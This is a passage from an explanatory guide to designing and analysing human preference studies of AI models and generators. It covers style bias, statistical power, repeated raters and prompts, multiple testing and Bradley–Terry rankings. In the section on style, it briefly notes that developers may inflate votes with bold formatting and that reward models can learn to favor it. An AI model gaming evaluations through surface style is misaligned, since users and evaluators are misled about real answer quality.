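These results fit two explanations. Formatting may sway people regardless of what the answer says, or stronger models may organise their answers better. Models with higher ratings did use more formatting, but this correlation of 0.60 is consistent with both explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes alone cannot show how much of the effect is bias and how much is quality. They recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the presentation but not the content.

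### Tastes in style differ

A style coefficient averages over people who may want opposite things. In Fradkin and colleagues' study, tables win 54% of the time for the average user, but 42% of users would rather not have them.

Users disagree even more about links. The average effect of a link is close to zero, at −0.06 in log-odds, but the standard deviation across users is 1.5. An answer with a link beats an otherwise identical one 81% of the time for a user one standard deviation above the average, and 17% of the time for a user one standard deviation below. An ordinary style-control regression would give links a coefficient near zero, and a developer might wrongly conclude that nobody cares about them.

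People agree more about length. At equal accuracy, a user with average tastes prefers an answer that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time, and only an estimated 9% of users prefer shorter answers. This makes it less likely that people prefer longer answers only because they contain fewer mistakes. However, an AI model graded the accuracy, and an accurate answer can still leave out something the user needs.

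Accuracy matters too, especially when one of the answers is inaccurate. An answer that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats one that scores 3 in 73% of comparisons, but an answer that scores 10 beats one that scores 7 in only 57%. Between two fairly accurate answers, a moderate difference in length can therefore matter as much as a difference in accuracy.

### Is style a nuisance or part of the product?

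The case for removing the effect of style is strongest when a study is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning. Style is also easy to change. Scale AI used models' raw output, and o3 often left out Markdown. Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but a developer could probably achieve much the same by adding a line to the model's instructions. Developers may also try to win votes by adding bold text instead of improving answers, and reward models trained on those votes can learn to favor bold text too.

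However, a clear layout helps people read the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning from teaching materials on average. Choosing between chatbots is a different task, but structure probably helps other readers too. Fradkin and colleagues also predict that telling Gemini 2.5 Pro a user's tastes would make its answers be preferred to its usual ones 68% of the time. If that is right, much of the benefit of personalisation to users would come from style.

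Controlling for style can remove real quality. Suppose a careful chatbot and a careless one answer 1,000 medical questions, and raters care only about whether an answer includes a necessary warning. The warning makes an answer longer, and an answer with it beats one without it 70% of the time:

| Which answer has the warning | Votes | Wins for the careful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the careful chatbot's | 600 | 420 |
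| Only the careless chatbot's | 200 | 60 |
| Both or neither, at equal length | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 |

The careful chatbot deserves the 58% of votes it wins. A regression that includes length but not warnings gives length a coefficient of 0.85 and the two chatbots equal scores, so the predicted win rate falls to 50%. The votes would be the same if raters had ignored the warnings and voted on length alone. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

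Adding more controls can make the problem worse. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the compar:IA rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The rank correlation was 0.72 without controls, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 after also controlling for length and language. Both declines are within the margin of error, so they do not prove that the controls removed ability from the ranking. But they also do not suggest that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

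For a claim about which system people prefer, the raw win rate should be the main result, with the style-controlled win rate beside it to show how much may depend on style. For a claim about accuracy, it is better to have someone check the facts than to rely on a regression to isolate accuracy.

### Regression, matching and rewriting

Researchers can also deal with style before they collect any votes, by matching outputs or rewriting them:

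| Design | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression after the votes | How wins vary with the measured features of the outputs | Unmeasured quality can vary with the same features |
| Matching outputs on length | Which system people prefer when lengths are similar | The matched outputs may be unusual |
| Rewriting an output with its content fixed | How much a change of style affects choices | The rewrite may also change the content |

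Matching by length works best when the systems often write answers of similar length. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared fact-checks written by people with ones written by a language model. Because the lengths differed, the researchers kept only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. The articles that the 99 participants read averaged 351 words for the human writers and 334 for the model, so length is unlikely to explain a preference between them. However, the sample excludes longer human articles, such as a 900-word one about a complicated rumour, so the result applies only to short human fact-checks.

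Researchers can instead ask a model to write to a set length, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did. This keeps every prompt in the study, but it compares chatbots under a limit that users don't normally impose.

Rewriting answers can provide evidence of cause and effect, because researchers decide which version each rater sees. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), crowd workers, experts and AI models compared machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. They rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The raters may not have cared about the factual errors or may not have noticed them, since a missing comma is easier to spot than a wrong date. Wu and Aji suggest judging accuracy, style and other qualities separately. Doing so improved the AI judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy,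 but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with versions revised by a language model to improve them. Raters tended to prefer the rewrites, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. The comparison measures the effect of the whole rewrite, so it can't show whether the vocabulary, the sentence length or some change in meaning was responsible. The longer legal documents that Yang and colleagues generated to reverse the length gap have the same weakness.

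Formatting is easier to isolate than length, since software can remove bold text and headings without changing a word. Suppose raters compare answers A and B when only one of them is formatted. B wins 60% of the time when it has the formatting and 50% when A does. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0. Half their sum is the preference for B's content, 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. Half their difference is the effect of formatting, also 0.20. The same formulas apply to position, and they work in both cases because the assignment is random, here done by software. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments two years later.

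### Colour, sharpness and loudness

Images and sound have this problem too. In the heron study, B's images may win because their colours are more saturated (more vivid) or their edges are sharper. The makers could measure the average saturation of each image and add the difference to the Bradley–Terry model. But saturation can also be part of the content. A picture of a heron at dusk needs an orange sky, so controlling for saturation could penalise B for following the prompt.

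Editing the images would be more informative. The makers could give both images in each pair the same average saturation, show these versions to new raters, and compare B's win rate with its rate on the originals. If B wins 55% of the original comparisons but only 51% of the edited ones, most of its lead probably comes from colour. The makers might then get much of B's advantage by adjusting the colour of A's images. They should first check the edited images by eye, since a filter that makes the sky duller may also turn the heron grey.

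Sharpness is harder to equalise. Blurring B's image to match A's may erase feathers that A's image lacks, which removes a real advantage. Sharpening A's image can leave bright outlines around the bird without adding detail. Raters should compare the originals for the main result, and the makers can use edited versions to study why B won.

Loudness is a simpler case, and researchers can match it before the test. Listeners can adjust the volume themselves, so a louder voice is rarely a better product. Few people adjust the colours of a generated image before they use it, so if B's users see vivid herons and like them, the effect of the colour should count towards B's 55%.

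## How many judgments, raters and prompts are needed

A study that is too small will usually miss a real preference, and the makers of B might then abandon a better generator. They can estimate this risk before recruiting anyone. They need to choose the smallest win rate worth detecting, the chance of a false alarm they will accept, and the power they want, which is the probability of detecting that win rate if it is real. They also need to allow for repetition, because 40 answers from one rater are less informative than one answer each from 40 raters.

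### The formula for independent choices

Suppose first that all n choices are independent, as they would be if each came from a new rater judging a new prompt. If people have no overall preference, B's observed win rate varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Researchers usually declare a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens 5% of the time when there is no overall preference. This false-alarm rate is α, and 1.96 is z₁₋α/₂, the point on a standard normal curve with 97.5% of the area to its left.

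Now suppose B's true win rate is 0.5 + δ. Observed rates vary around that value, with almost the same standard error. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. This second distance is z₁₋β, where 1 − β is the power. Adding the two distances gives

δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × 0.5/√n,

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²).

| True win rate | Margin δ | Choices for 80% power | Choices for 90% power |
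|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 197 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 88 | 117 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. If the heron study's 1,200 judgments were independent, the study would have 93% power to detect a 55% win rate.

The formula counts only decisive choices, so a study with a tie button needs more votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same formula to votes from Arena and found a median tie rate of 11% among pairs of models with many votes, but 21% among the closest pairs. At a 21% tie rate, a study needs about 995 votes to get 785 decisive ones.

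The table also covers only tests of whether B's win rate differs from 50%. The makers claimed that people prefer B at least 55% of the time, which is harder to show. If the true rate is exactly 55%, about half of all studies will observe a lower rate, however large they are. If the true rate is 60%, about 770 choices give 80% power to show that it is above 55%.

### The same calculation for ratings

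In a paired rating study, each rater scores both images for a prompt, and the researchers analyse the difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ_d, the number of pairs needed to detect an average difference of D points is

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × σ_d² / D².

Suppose scores for each generator have a standard deviation of one point, and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference within pairs is then σ_d² = 2 × 1² × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points with 80% power takes 785 pairs, or 1,570 ratings. If separate groups rated the two generators, the scores would be uncorrelated and the study would need twice as many ratings.

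In Thurstone's model, a 55% win rate means that the average difference between raters' impressions of the two outputs is 0.126 of that difference's standard deviation. If raters could report their impressions exactly, about 500 pairs of ratings would have the same power as 785 choices. But 500 pairs take 1,000 ratings, and real ratings are less exact, so finding out which of two systems people prefer usually takes fewer judgments with choices.

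### How close real comparisons are

Most of the Arena comparisons that Lee analysed needed few votes to settle. Thirty-four pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes, and their median margin was 0.32, which 26 votes would detect with 90% power. Six pairs were near-ties, with win rates within ten percentage points of 50%. Those six needed a median of 506 votes.

Six pairs are too few to show how common near-ties are, and frequently compared models may be unusual. A developer testing a small update is more likely to face a near-tie than someone comparing two unrelated chatbots. Lee found near-ties in 14% of comparisons of generated images and 41% of pairs of coding models, but some of those comparisons had only ten votes. The standard error is then 16 percentage points, so some near-ties and large differences may have been mistaken for each other.

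Curated prompts might make differences between models easier to detect. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, using pairs of models that appeared in both. Win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, where the median variance was 0.066, than on Arena, where it was 0.102. Lee attributes this to curation, which removes some of the noise from users' varied prompts.

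The evidence for that explanation is weak. Almost every Arena prompt gets only one vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate is either 0 or 1. The variance between Arena prompts therefore includes all the randomness of single votes, while MT-Bench has several votes per question. Margins also weren't clearly larger on MT-Bench. The median margin across all pairs with enough votes was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, although Lee found MT-Bench differences easier to detect in samples of equal size.

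### Why a pilot of 50 is too small

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the main study would need about 731 judgments for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval for that win rate is 42% to 70%. The study would need only 66 judgments if the true rate were 70%, and there would be no difference to detect if it were 50%.

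Suppose B's true win rate is 55%. In more than a quarter of pilots of this size, B's observed win rate will be 60% or higher. Makers who trusted such a pilot would plan for at most 263 judgments, which gives at most 37% power at the true rate. In about as many pilots, B's observed win rate will be 50% or lower, and the makers might then cancel a worthwhile study.

Across Arena pairs, Lee found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the margins after the first 50 votes and the final margins. Fifty votes are therefore enough to tell a lopsided comparison from a close one, but not to tell a 52% win rate from a 58% one. Whatever the pilot shows, study designers should base the number of votes on the smallest win rate that would change their decision.

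### Dividing judgments between kinds of prompt

If a few kinds of prompt account for most of the differences between the generators, researchers can gain by screening every kind first and then collecting more judgments on the most informative. If the differences are spread over many kinds, Lee proves that no scheme does much better in the worst case than sampling each kind in proportion to its use. When Lee replayed existing votes, the two-stage method did not help on Arena. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still very low.

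These theorems measure the difference between two systems by the average squared margin, which ignores the direction of each preference. Suppose B wins 70% of choices on animals and 30% on street scenes, and users request the two equally often. The average squared margin is 0.04, the same as if B won 70% everywhere. But B's overall win rate is 50%, so a test of the overall rate would find no difference, however many judgments it used.

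If each prompt gets one judgment and nobody has sorted the prompts into kinds, these votes are statistically identical to coin tosses. Lee's proof that such differences are detectable uses a test that must be given the size and direction of the margin on every prompt. In practice, researchers have to sort the prompts in advance or collect several judgments on each one.

Proportional sampling is sensible for estimating an overall win rate because judgments are about equally noisy for every kind of prompt. The variance of one choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.21 when p is 70%, so no kind of prompt needs much more than its share of the judgments.

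### Repeated raters and repeated prompts

The 1,200 heron judgments come from 30 people and 40 prompts, so they are not independent. A rater who likes glossy images will tend to choose B repeatedly, and many raters will choose B on a prompt that suits it.

To measure the effect, we score each judgment 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins, and treat the score as the sum of the overall win rate, the rater's general leaning, the prompt's general leaning and everything else. The variance of one judgment is σ². Raters' leanings account for a share ρ_rater of σ², and ρ_rater is also the correlation between one rater's judgments on two different prompts. Prompts' leanings account for a share ρ_prompt.

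When R raters all judge the same P prompts, averaging divides the raters' part of the variance by R, the prompts' part by P and the rest by R × P. The variance of the observed win rate is therefore

σ² × [ρ_rater/R + ρ_prompt/P + (1 − ρ_rater − ρ_prompt)/(R × P)].

With independent judgments, it would be σ²/(R × P). The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (P − 1)ρ_rater + (R − 1)ρ_prompt.

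Suppose ρ_rater is 0.05 and ρ_prompt is 0.10. B's win rate then has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across raters and 16 across prompts. For the heron study, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 + 29 × 0.10 = 5.85. The 1,200 judgments therefore carry about as much information as 205 independent ones, and the power to detect a 55% win rate falls from 93% to 30%. If the makers analysed the judgments as independent, they would find a "significant" difference between two equally good generators about 42% of the time.

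The makers need more prompts as well as more raters. With only 40 prompts, even an unlimited number of raters would provide at most as much information as 40/0.10 = 400 independent judgments, which gives about 52% power.

The formula also works when raters judge different prompts, if P is the number of prompts each rater judges and R is the number of raters who judge each prompt. The table compares five ways to collect 1,200 judgments, using the earlier estimates of five minutes for instructions and practice, 15 seconds per trial and pay of $16 an hour. "Fresh" prompts are ones that no other rater sees.

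| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments | Power at a 55% win rate | Raters' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 raters, all judging the same 40 prompts | 5.85 | 205 | 30% | $120 |
| 300 raters, each judging 4 of the same 40 prompts | 4.05 | 296 | 41% | $480 |
| 30 raters, each judging 40 fresh prompts | 2.95 | 407 | 52% | $120 |
| 120 raters, each judging 10 fresh prompts | 1.45 | 828 | 82% | $240 |
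| 300 raters, each judging 4 fresh prompts | 1.15 | 1,043 | 90% | $480 |

The last design is the most powerful but spends most of its budget on instructions. If starting a new rater costs as much as C trials, the cheapest number of fresh prompts per rater is about

√(C × (1 − ρ_rater) / ρ_rater).

Five minutes of preparation takes as long as 20 trials, so C is 20 and the formula gives 19.5. A study of 77 raters with 20 fresh prompts each would have 80% power and cost about $205. The makers would need 1,540 prompts, which they could draw from their logs.

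If the claim is only about those 40 prompts, differences between them are part of the result and don't add sampling error. The design effect drops to 2.85, but the makers can no longer say that the win rate applies to users' requests in general.

The correlations of 0.05 and 0.10 are assumptions. The best source for real values is an earlier study with similar raters and prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes generalizability theory, in which researchers estimate how much variance comes from each source and then calculate how many items and raters they need.

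Arena data are a poor guide to how standard errors would change if 30 people judged every prompt. When Lee adjusted the standard errors for repeated prompts, they hardly changed, because more than 99.9% of prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. Lee did not adjust for repeated voters.

### More raters per prompt or more prompts

For an overall win rate, a judgment on a new prompt is usually more useful than another judgment on an old one. The same is true when professional translators evaluate translations. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three translators mark errors in each translation from 13 or 15 systems. They simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. A simulated study counted as stable if, for every pair of systems it found significantly different, a repeat put the two in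 the same order.

For a fixed number of ratings, Riley and colleagues recommend rating each translation once and covering as many documents as possible, instead of rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend that one translator judge every system's version of a document, so that a harsh translator does not penalise only some systems. They caution that the best balance may differ for other tasks.

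Other research suggests using many more raters per item when comparing models that predict human ratings, such as how offensive people find a tweet. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated tests of two such models. When the measure was the average size of the error, extra raters helped more than extra items, and the results suggested that as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile. Extra items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average.

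The difference comes from how each measure uses the human average. Adding raters makes that average more precise, and any change in the average changes the size of the error. But a small change rarely alters which model is closer to it, so the count of wins stays much the same.

Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one person normally rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated new studies by resampling real raters, so that each person's habits carried over from item to item. For comments rated for toxicity, accounting for these habits raised the number of ratings needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy from about 500 to about 2,500. These numbers are approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets.

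The best number of raters per item depends on the measure and the data. For the comments, it was one for accuracy, which depends on the majority's label, and 20 for the average error. For 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, it was 100 for the average error.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that, according to related work, benchmarks need at least ten raters per example instead of the usual three to five. That advice makes sense when a benchmark has to capture the range of human opinion, but it could be inefficient for estimating B's overall win rate. With ρ_prompt at 0.10, ten raters per prompt add 9 × 0.10 = 0.9 to the design effect, so the study would need many more judgments than one that used a new prompt for each judgment.

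Using many raters per prompt is worthwhile when the makers want to know about individual prompts. With 30 raters, they can estimate B's win rate on the heron prompt to within about 18 percentage points, and they need 96 to get within ten. Using several raters per prompt also makes sense when outputs are expensive. The formula for trials per rater still applies, with C as the cost of preparing a new pair of outputs and ρ_prompt in place of ρ_rater. If a new pair of long videos costs as much as nine judgments and ρ_prompt is 0.10, the cheapest plan is √(9 × 0.9/0.1) = 9 raters per pair.

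### Two planned studies

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a written description into a furnished 3D room. The researchers planned their human study to detect a win rate of 63% or more with 95% power, which takes about 190 independent choices. They recruited 205 people to judge 15 pairs of scenes each and collected 3,051 valid responses. This gave about 220 responses for each comparison of two systems, or roughly one per participant. If the pairs were spread evenly across participants, repeated judgments by the same person would have had little effect on any single comparison.

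The plan suited the main question, because SceneSmith won 88% to 95% of realism judgments against rival systems on single rooms. It was less suitable for testing SceneSmith's own components. When Pfaff and colleagues removed one component at a time, the full system won only 51.8% to 54.8% of realism judgments in three of the six tests, none of them significantly. They estimated that detecting effects this small would take 6 to 18 times as many comparisons. For 51.8%, the formula gives about 10,000 choices at 95% power, or about 45 times as many as they had.

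In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to estimate how many judgments are needed to rank 24 systems, which a formula for two systems does not show. They compared software that turns piano recordings into sheet music. In each trial, a listener heard the original recording and computer performances of two transcriptions, then chose the performance that better matched the original.

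Before recruiting, the researchers simulated listeners who each completed 30 trials, then ranked the systems from the simulated choices. A simulated study succeeded if the whole ranking and the top five were stable and different ways of combining the choices agreed. Power here means the share of simulated studies that succeeded:

| Listeners | Judgments | Power in 300 simulated studies |
|---|---|---|
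| 40 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

Eighty listeners were enough to meet the 90% target. The researchers aimed for 100 to allow for dropouts and poor responses, and 106 took part. Their 3,180 judgments averaged only about 12 for each of the 276 possible pairs of systems. That is far too few to settle most pairs on their own, but each system appeared in about 265 judgments, which the Bradley–Terry model combined.

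The simulated power for 80 listeners had a 95% interval of 89% to 95%, so a larger sample was a sensible precaution. The results also depend on the differences the researchers assumed between the systems. If the real differences were smaller, the ranking would be harder to recover.

B's makers could simulate their study in the same way. They would give each simulated rater and prompt a leaning towards one generator, generate the choices, run the planned analysis and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of runs that give a significant result is the study's power. They should also run the simulation with two equally good generators. If much more than 5% of those runs give a significant result, the analysis doesn't account for some of the repetition in the data.

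### Many comparisons

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests of equally good systems at a significance threshold of α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing α by the number of tests. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten systems would then require a threshold of 0.05/45 = 0.0011 for each test. At that threshold, detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power would take about 1,680 independent choices per pair, compared with 785 at 0.05.

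The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. They find the last p-value below its limit, then count that result and every one before it as significant.

*PreferenceScene* (2026), another study of generated rooms, used this correction for 12 tests, covering two questions about each of six rival systems. Twenty participants each judged six pairs per rival, or 720 trials in all. The new system's lowest win rate was 68.3% of 120 trials, about four standard errors above 50%. The researchers treated the trials as independent even though each person contributed six to every test. A design effect of 2 would reduce the difference to 2.8 standard errors, which would probably still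 be significant. A 58% win rate from the same number of trials would not be significant even without any adjustment.

The easiest way to limit false positives is to run fewer tests. If the makers name one main comparison in advance, B against A on overall preference, they can test it at the full 5% level and report results for separate kinds of prompt as exploratory.

### Looking at results early

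Researchers who check the results as they arrive and stop at the first significant one also raise the false-alarm rate. If the systems are equally good and every check uses a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate is 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Adding another 200 judgments because a result was almost significant raises the rate for the same reason.

A group sequential design lets researchers check results early by using stricter thresholds. The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets a very strict threshold at first and one close to the usual threshold at the end. With five checks, it raises the maximum sample needed to detect a 55% win rate only from 785 to about 807 independent choices. At the first check, after about 161 choices, B would need an observed win rate of at least 68% to be declared the winner. At the last check, 53.6% would be enough.

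The Pocock rule uses the same threshold at every check, so it stops the study sooner when the difference is large, but its maximum sample is bigger, at about 965. Either rule suits a study in which each judgment is expensive. In the heron study, where 77 raters cost about $205, it is simpler to fix the number of raters and wait for all the results.

If the makers plan early checks, they should recruit in complete batches, with the same balance of positions and prompts in each. They also have to account for the design effect in each check, since 161 judgments from eight people provide less information than 161 independent ones. If they stop early, the observed win rate will tend to be too high, because a lucky run makes stopping more likely.

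### Showing that two systems are equivalent

A non-significant result does not show that two systems are equally good. When Pfaff and colleagues removed the critic, a component that reviews each room design, the full system won 51.8% of realism judgments against the reduced one. They describe the preference scores as similar and note that the reduced version is 70% cheaper. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.2% to 58.4%, so the critic could make the rooms noticeably more realistic or slightly less so.

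Even a well-powered null result rules out only differences of about the size the study was designed to detect. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods for helping chatbots infer what users are thinking. For 80% power to detect agreement of 0.10 on Kendall's W, the researchers needed 37 people to compare four systems and 30 to compare five. They recruited 50 for each group and found no strong, consistent preferences. They reasonably concluded that any differences were probably subtle, since the study could have missed weaker preferences.

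To demonstrate equivalence, the makers first have to decide how large a difference they can ignore. Suppose they would treat any win rate between 45% and 55% as a practical tie. They then test whether the true rate is above 45% and whether it is below 55%, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. If the true rate is exactly 50% and the limits are 0.5 ± Δ, the number of independent choices is about

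n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / (4Δ²).

The power term uses β/2 because the observed rate can stray too far in either direction.

| Limits | Choices for 80% power | Choices for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 857 | 1,083 |
| 47% to 53% | 2,379 | 3,007 |
| 48% to 52% | 5,353 | 6,764 |

With limits of 45% and 55%, the sample is only slightly larger than the 785 choices needed to detect a 55% win rate. But if the makers think a 55% win rate is worth having, they can't reasonably call it a tie, so they need narrower limits and a much larger sample. The sample sizes in the table are for systems that are exactly equal. If B's true win rate is 52%, showing that it is between 45% and 55% with 80% power takes about 1,720 choices, twice as many.

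A study needs fewer judgments when only one direction matters. If B costs less to run than A, its makers may only need to show that B's win rate is above 45%, since they can also replace A if people prefer B. If the true rate is 50%, this takes about 620 independent choices for 80% power at the 5% level.

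## Analysing and reporting the results

Suppose B won 660 of the 1,200 choices in the heron study, or 55%. The interval around that figure depends on whether the makers treat the raters and prompts as samples from larger groups.

| What the analysis allows for | 95% interval for B's win rate | What the makers may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (1,200 independent choices) | 52% to 58% | Nothing from this design. The interval would support a preference for B if every choice had come from a new rater on a new prompt |
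| Repeated raters | 50% to 60% | On these 40 prompts, people like these raters probably lean towards B |
| Repeated raters and repeated prompts | 48% to 62% | On users' requests in general, B may well be ahead, but a slight preference for A is still possible |

The first interval uses a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/1,200), or 1.4 percentage points. The other two multiply that standard error by the square root of the design effect. If the correlations assumed in planning were right, the design effect is 2.85 for claims about these 40 prompts and 5.85 for claims about requests in general. None of the three intervals supports the original claim that people choose B at least 55% of the time, because that would require an interval entirely above 55%.

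The makers can calculate the second interval in a spreadsheet. They work out B's win rate for each rater, average the 30 rates, and divide their standard deviation by √30 to get the standard error. The standard deviation is 13.3 points, so the standard error is 2.4 points. A t-test on the 30 rates gives a p-value just under 0.05, which is weak evidence even for the narrower claim.

### A model with raters, prompts and position

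A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the repetition from the data instead of assuming it. For rater i and prompt j,

ln(P(B wins) / P(A wins)) = β₀ + β₁x_ij + u_i + v_j.

Here x_ij is 1 if B is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so β₁ is the advantage of the left side and β₀ is the preference for B with position balanced. The term u_i is rater i's general leaning towards B, and v_j is the leaning towards B that prompt j produces in all raters. The model treats both as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each. In the heron study, β₀ would be about 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14, which again gives an interval of about 48% to 62%.

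The estimate of β₀ describes a typical rater on a typical prompt, which can differ from the average over all raters and prompts. If raters' leanings had a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds and the typical rater chose B 73% of the time, B's average win rate would be about 65%. The difference is less than a percentage point in the heron study, but makers who want the share of all choices should average the model's predictions over raters and prompts.

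A preference that looks statistically secure can become uncertain once the analysis accounts for differences between raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories by different AI models. GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against the older GPT-4o. Treating the votes as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%, but a statistical model with terms for story pairs and readers gave 43% to 78%, which includes an even split. Across the whole study, one reader chose the newer "reasoning" models 80% of the time and another only 37%, and seven people are too few to show what readers in general would choose.

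A binomial test, which treats every choice as a separate coin toss, is enough when each rater gives one judgment on a prompt that nobody else sees. If each rater gives one judgment but several raters share a few prompts, the test supports a claim about those prompts only. The test can also be adequate if the choices show no general leanings by rater or prompt. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), where people guessed whether poems were by a human or an AI, the estimated variation between participants and between poems was effectively zero. With few raters or prompts, however, an estimate of zero may just mean that the study could not measure the variation. It is safer to plan for the mixed model and report the estimated variation.

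Another option is to keep an ordinary regression and correct its standard errors for repeated answers by the same person. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* did this, on the grounds that the main source of dependence between answers was that each reader gave several. In the heron study, correcting only for raters would ignore the prompts, which contribute more of the uncertainty than the raters do.

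### Resampling raters and prompts

A bootstrap reaches an interval without assuming bell curves. The software does the following:

1. It draws 30 raters at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. It draws 40 prompts from the original 40 in the same way.
3. It collects the judgments for every drawn combination of rater and prompt and calculates B's win rate.
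4. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

Software that resamples ratings must keep each rater's answers together. Pandita and colleagues compared two ways of resampling safety ratings of 350 conversations. One drew raters for the whole dataset. The other drew them separately for each conversation, so it did not preserve which ratings came from the same person. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two simulated models was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second. When different groups of raters judge different batches of items, they resample whole batches first, then the items and raters within each batch.

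Resampling raters and prompts together makes the interval slightly too wide, because it counts some of the leftover noise more than once. For the heron study, the interval would be about 47% to 63%. Resampling only one of them can make the interval much too narrow. In the story study, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of resamples of the story pairs, but the preference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between readers.

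### Scores and ranks for several systems

Suppose the makers add generator C and collect 400 choices for each of the three pairs. They can fit Bradley–Terry scores with a method that *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) traces to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Each system starts with a strength p of 1, where p is the exponential of its score. The software then repeatedly replaces system i's strength with

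(total wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (p_i + p_j)),

where n_ij is the number of choices between i and j. After each round it rescales the strengths so that their product is 1, and it stops when they no longer change.

If B beats A 55% of the time, C beats A 60% and C beats B 58%, the fitted strengths are 0.82 for A, 0.96 for B and 1.28 for C, which give predicted win rates of 54%, 61% and 57%. Each prediction is one point off, well within the standard error of 2.5 points for 400 independent choices, so one score per system is adequate here. The sum of (observed wins − predicted wins)² / (n × P × (1 − P)) over the three pairs is 0.45. With one loop of pairs, the makers compare this sum with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.50. A large sum would be a reason to look for circular preferences, but repeated raters and prompts can also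 inflate it. The makers should therefore judge it against simulated studies with the same repetition.

The fitting method gives no uncertainty intervals, but refitting the scores in every bootstrap sample does, as does a Bayesian version of the model. The model can also include terms for raters and outputs. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) uses such terms for six commercial speech systems with eight voices each. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one clip over another are the difference between the clips' strengths plus a listener-specific bias towards the first or second clip. A clip's strength is the sum of terms for its system, its voice, the recording and the listener's view of that system.

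Listeners' preferences for which voice to talk to varied about three-quarters as much between voices within a system as between systems. Researchers who test only one voice per system could therefore mistake a good voice for a good system, and adding more listeners would not fix that.

A system's rank needs its own interval, since a system listed third may actually be second or fifth. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises a simple way to calculate this interval for a system B, by counting the systems whose score intervals lie entirely above B's and those whose intervals lie entirely below it. If two of ten systems are clearly above B and five clearly below, B's rank is between 3 and 5.

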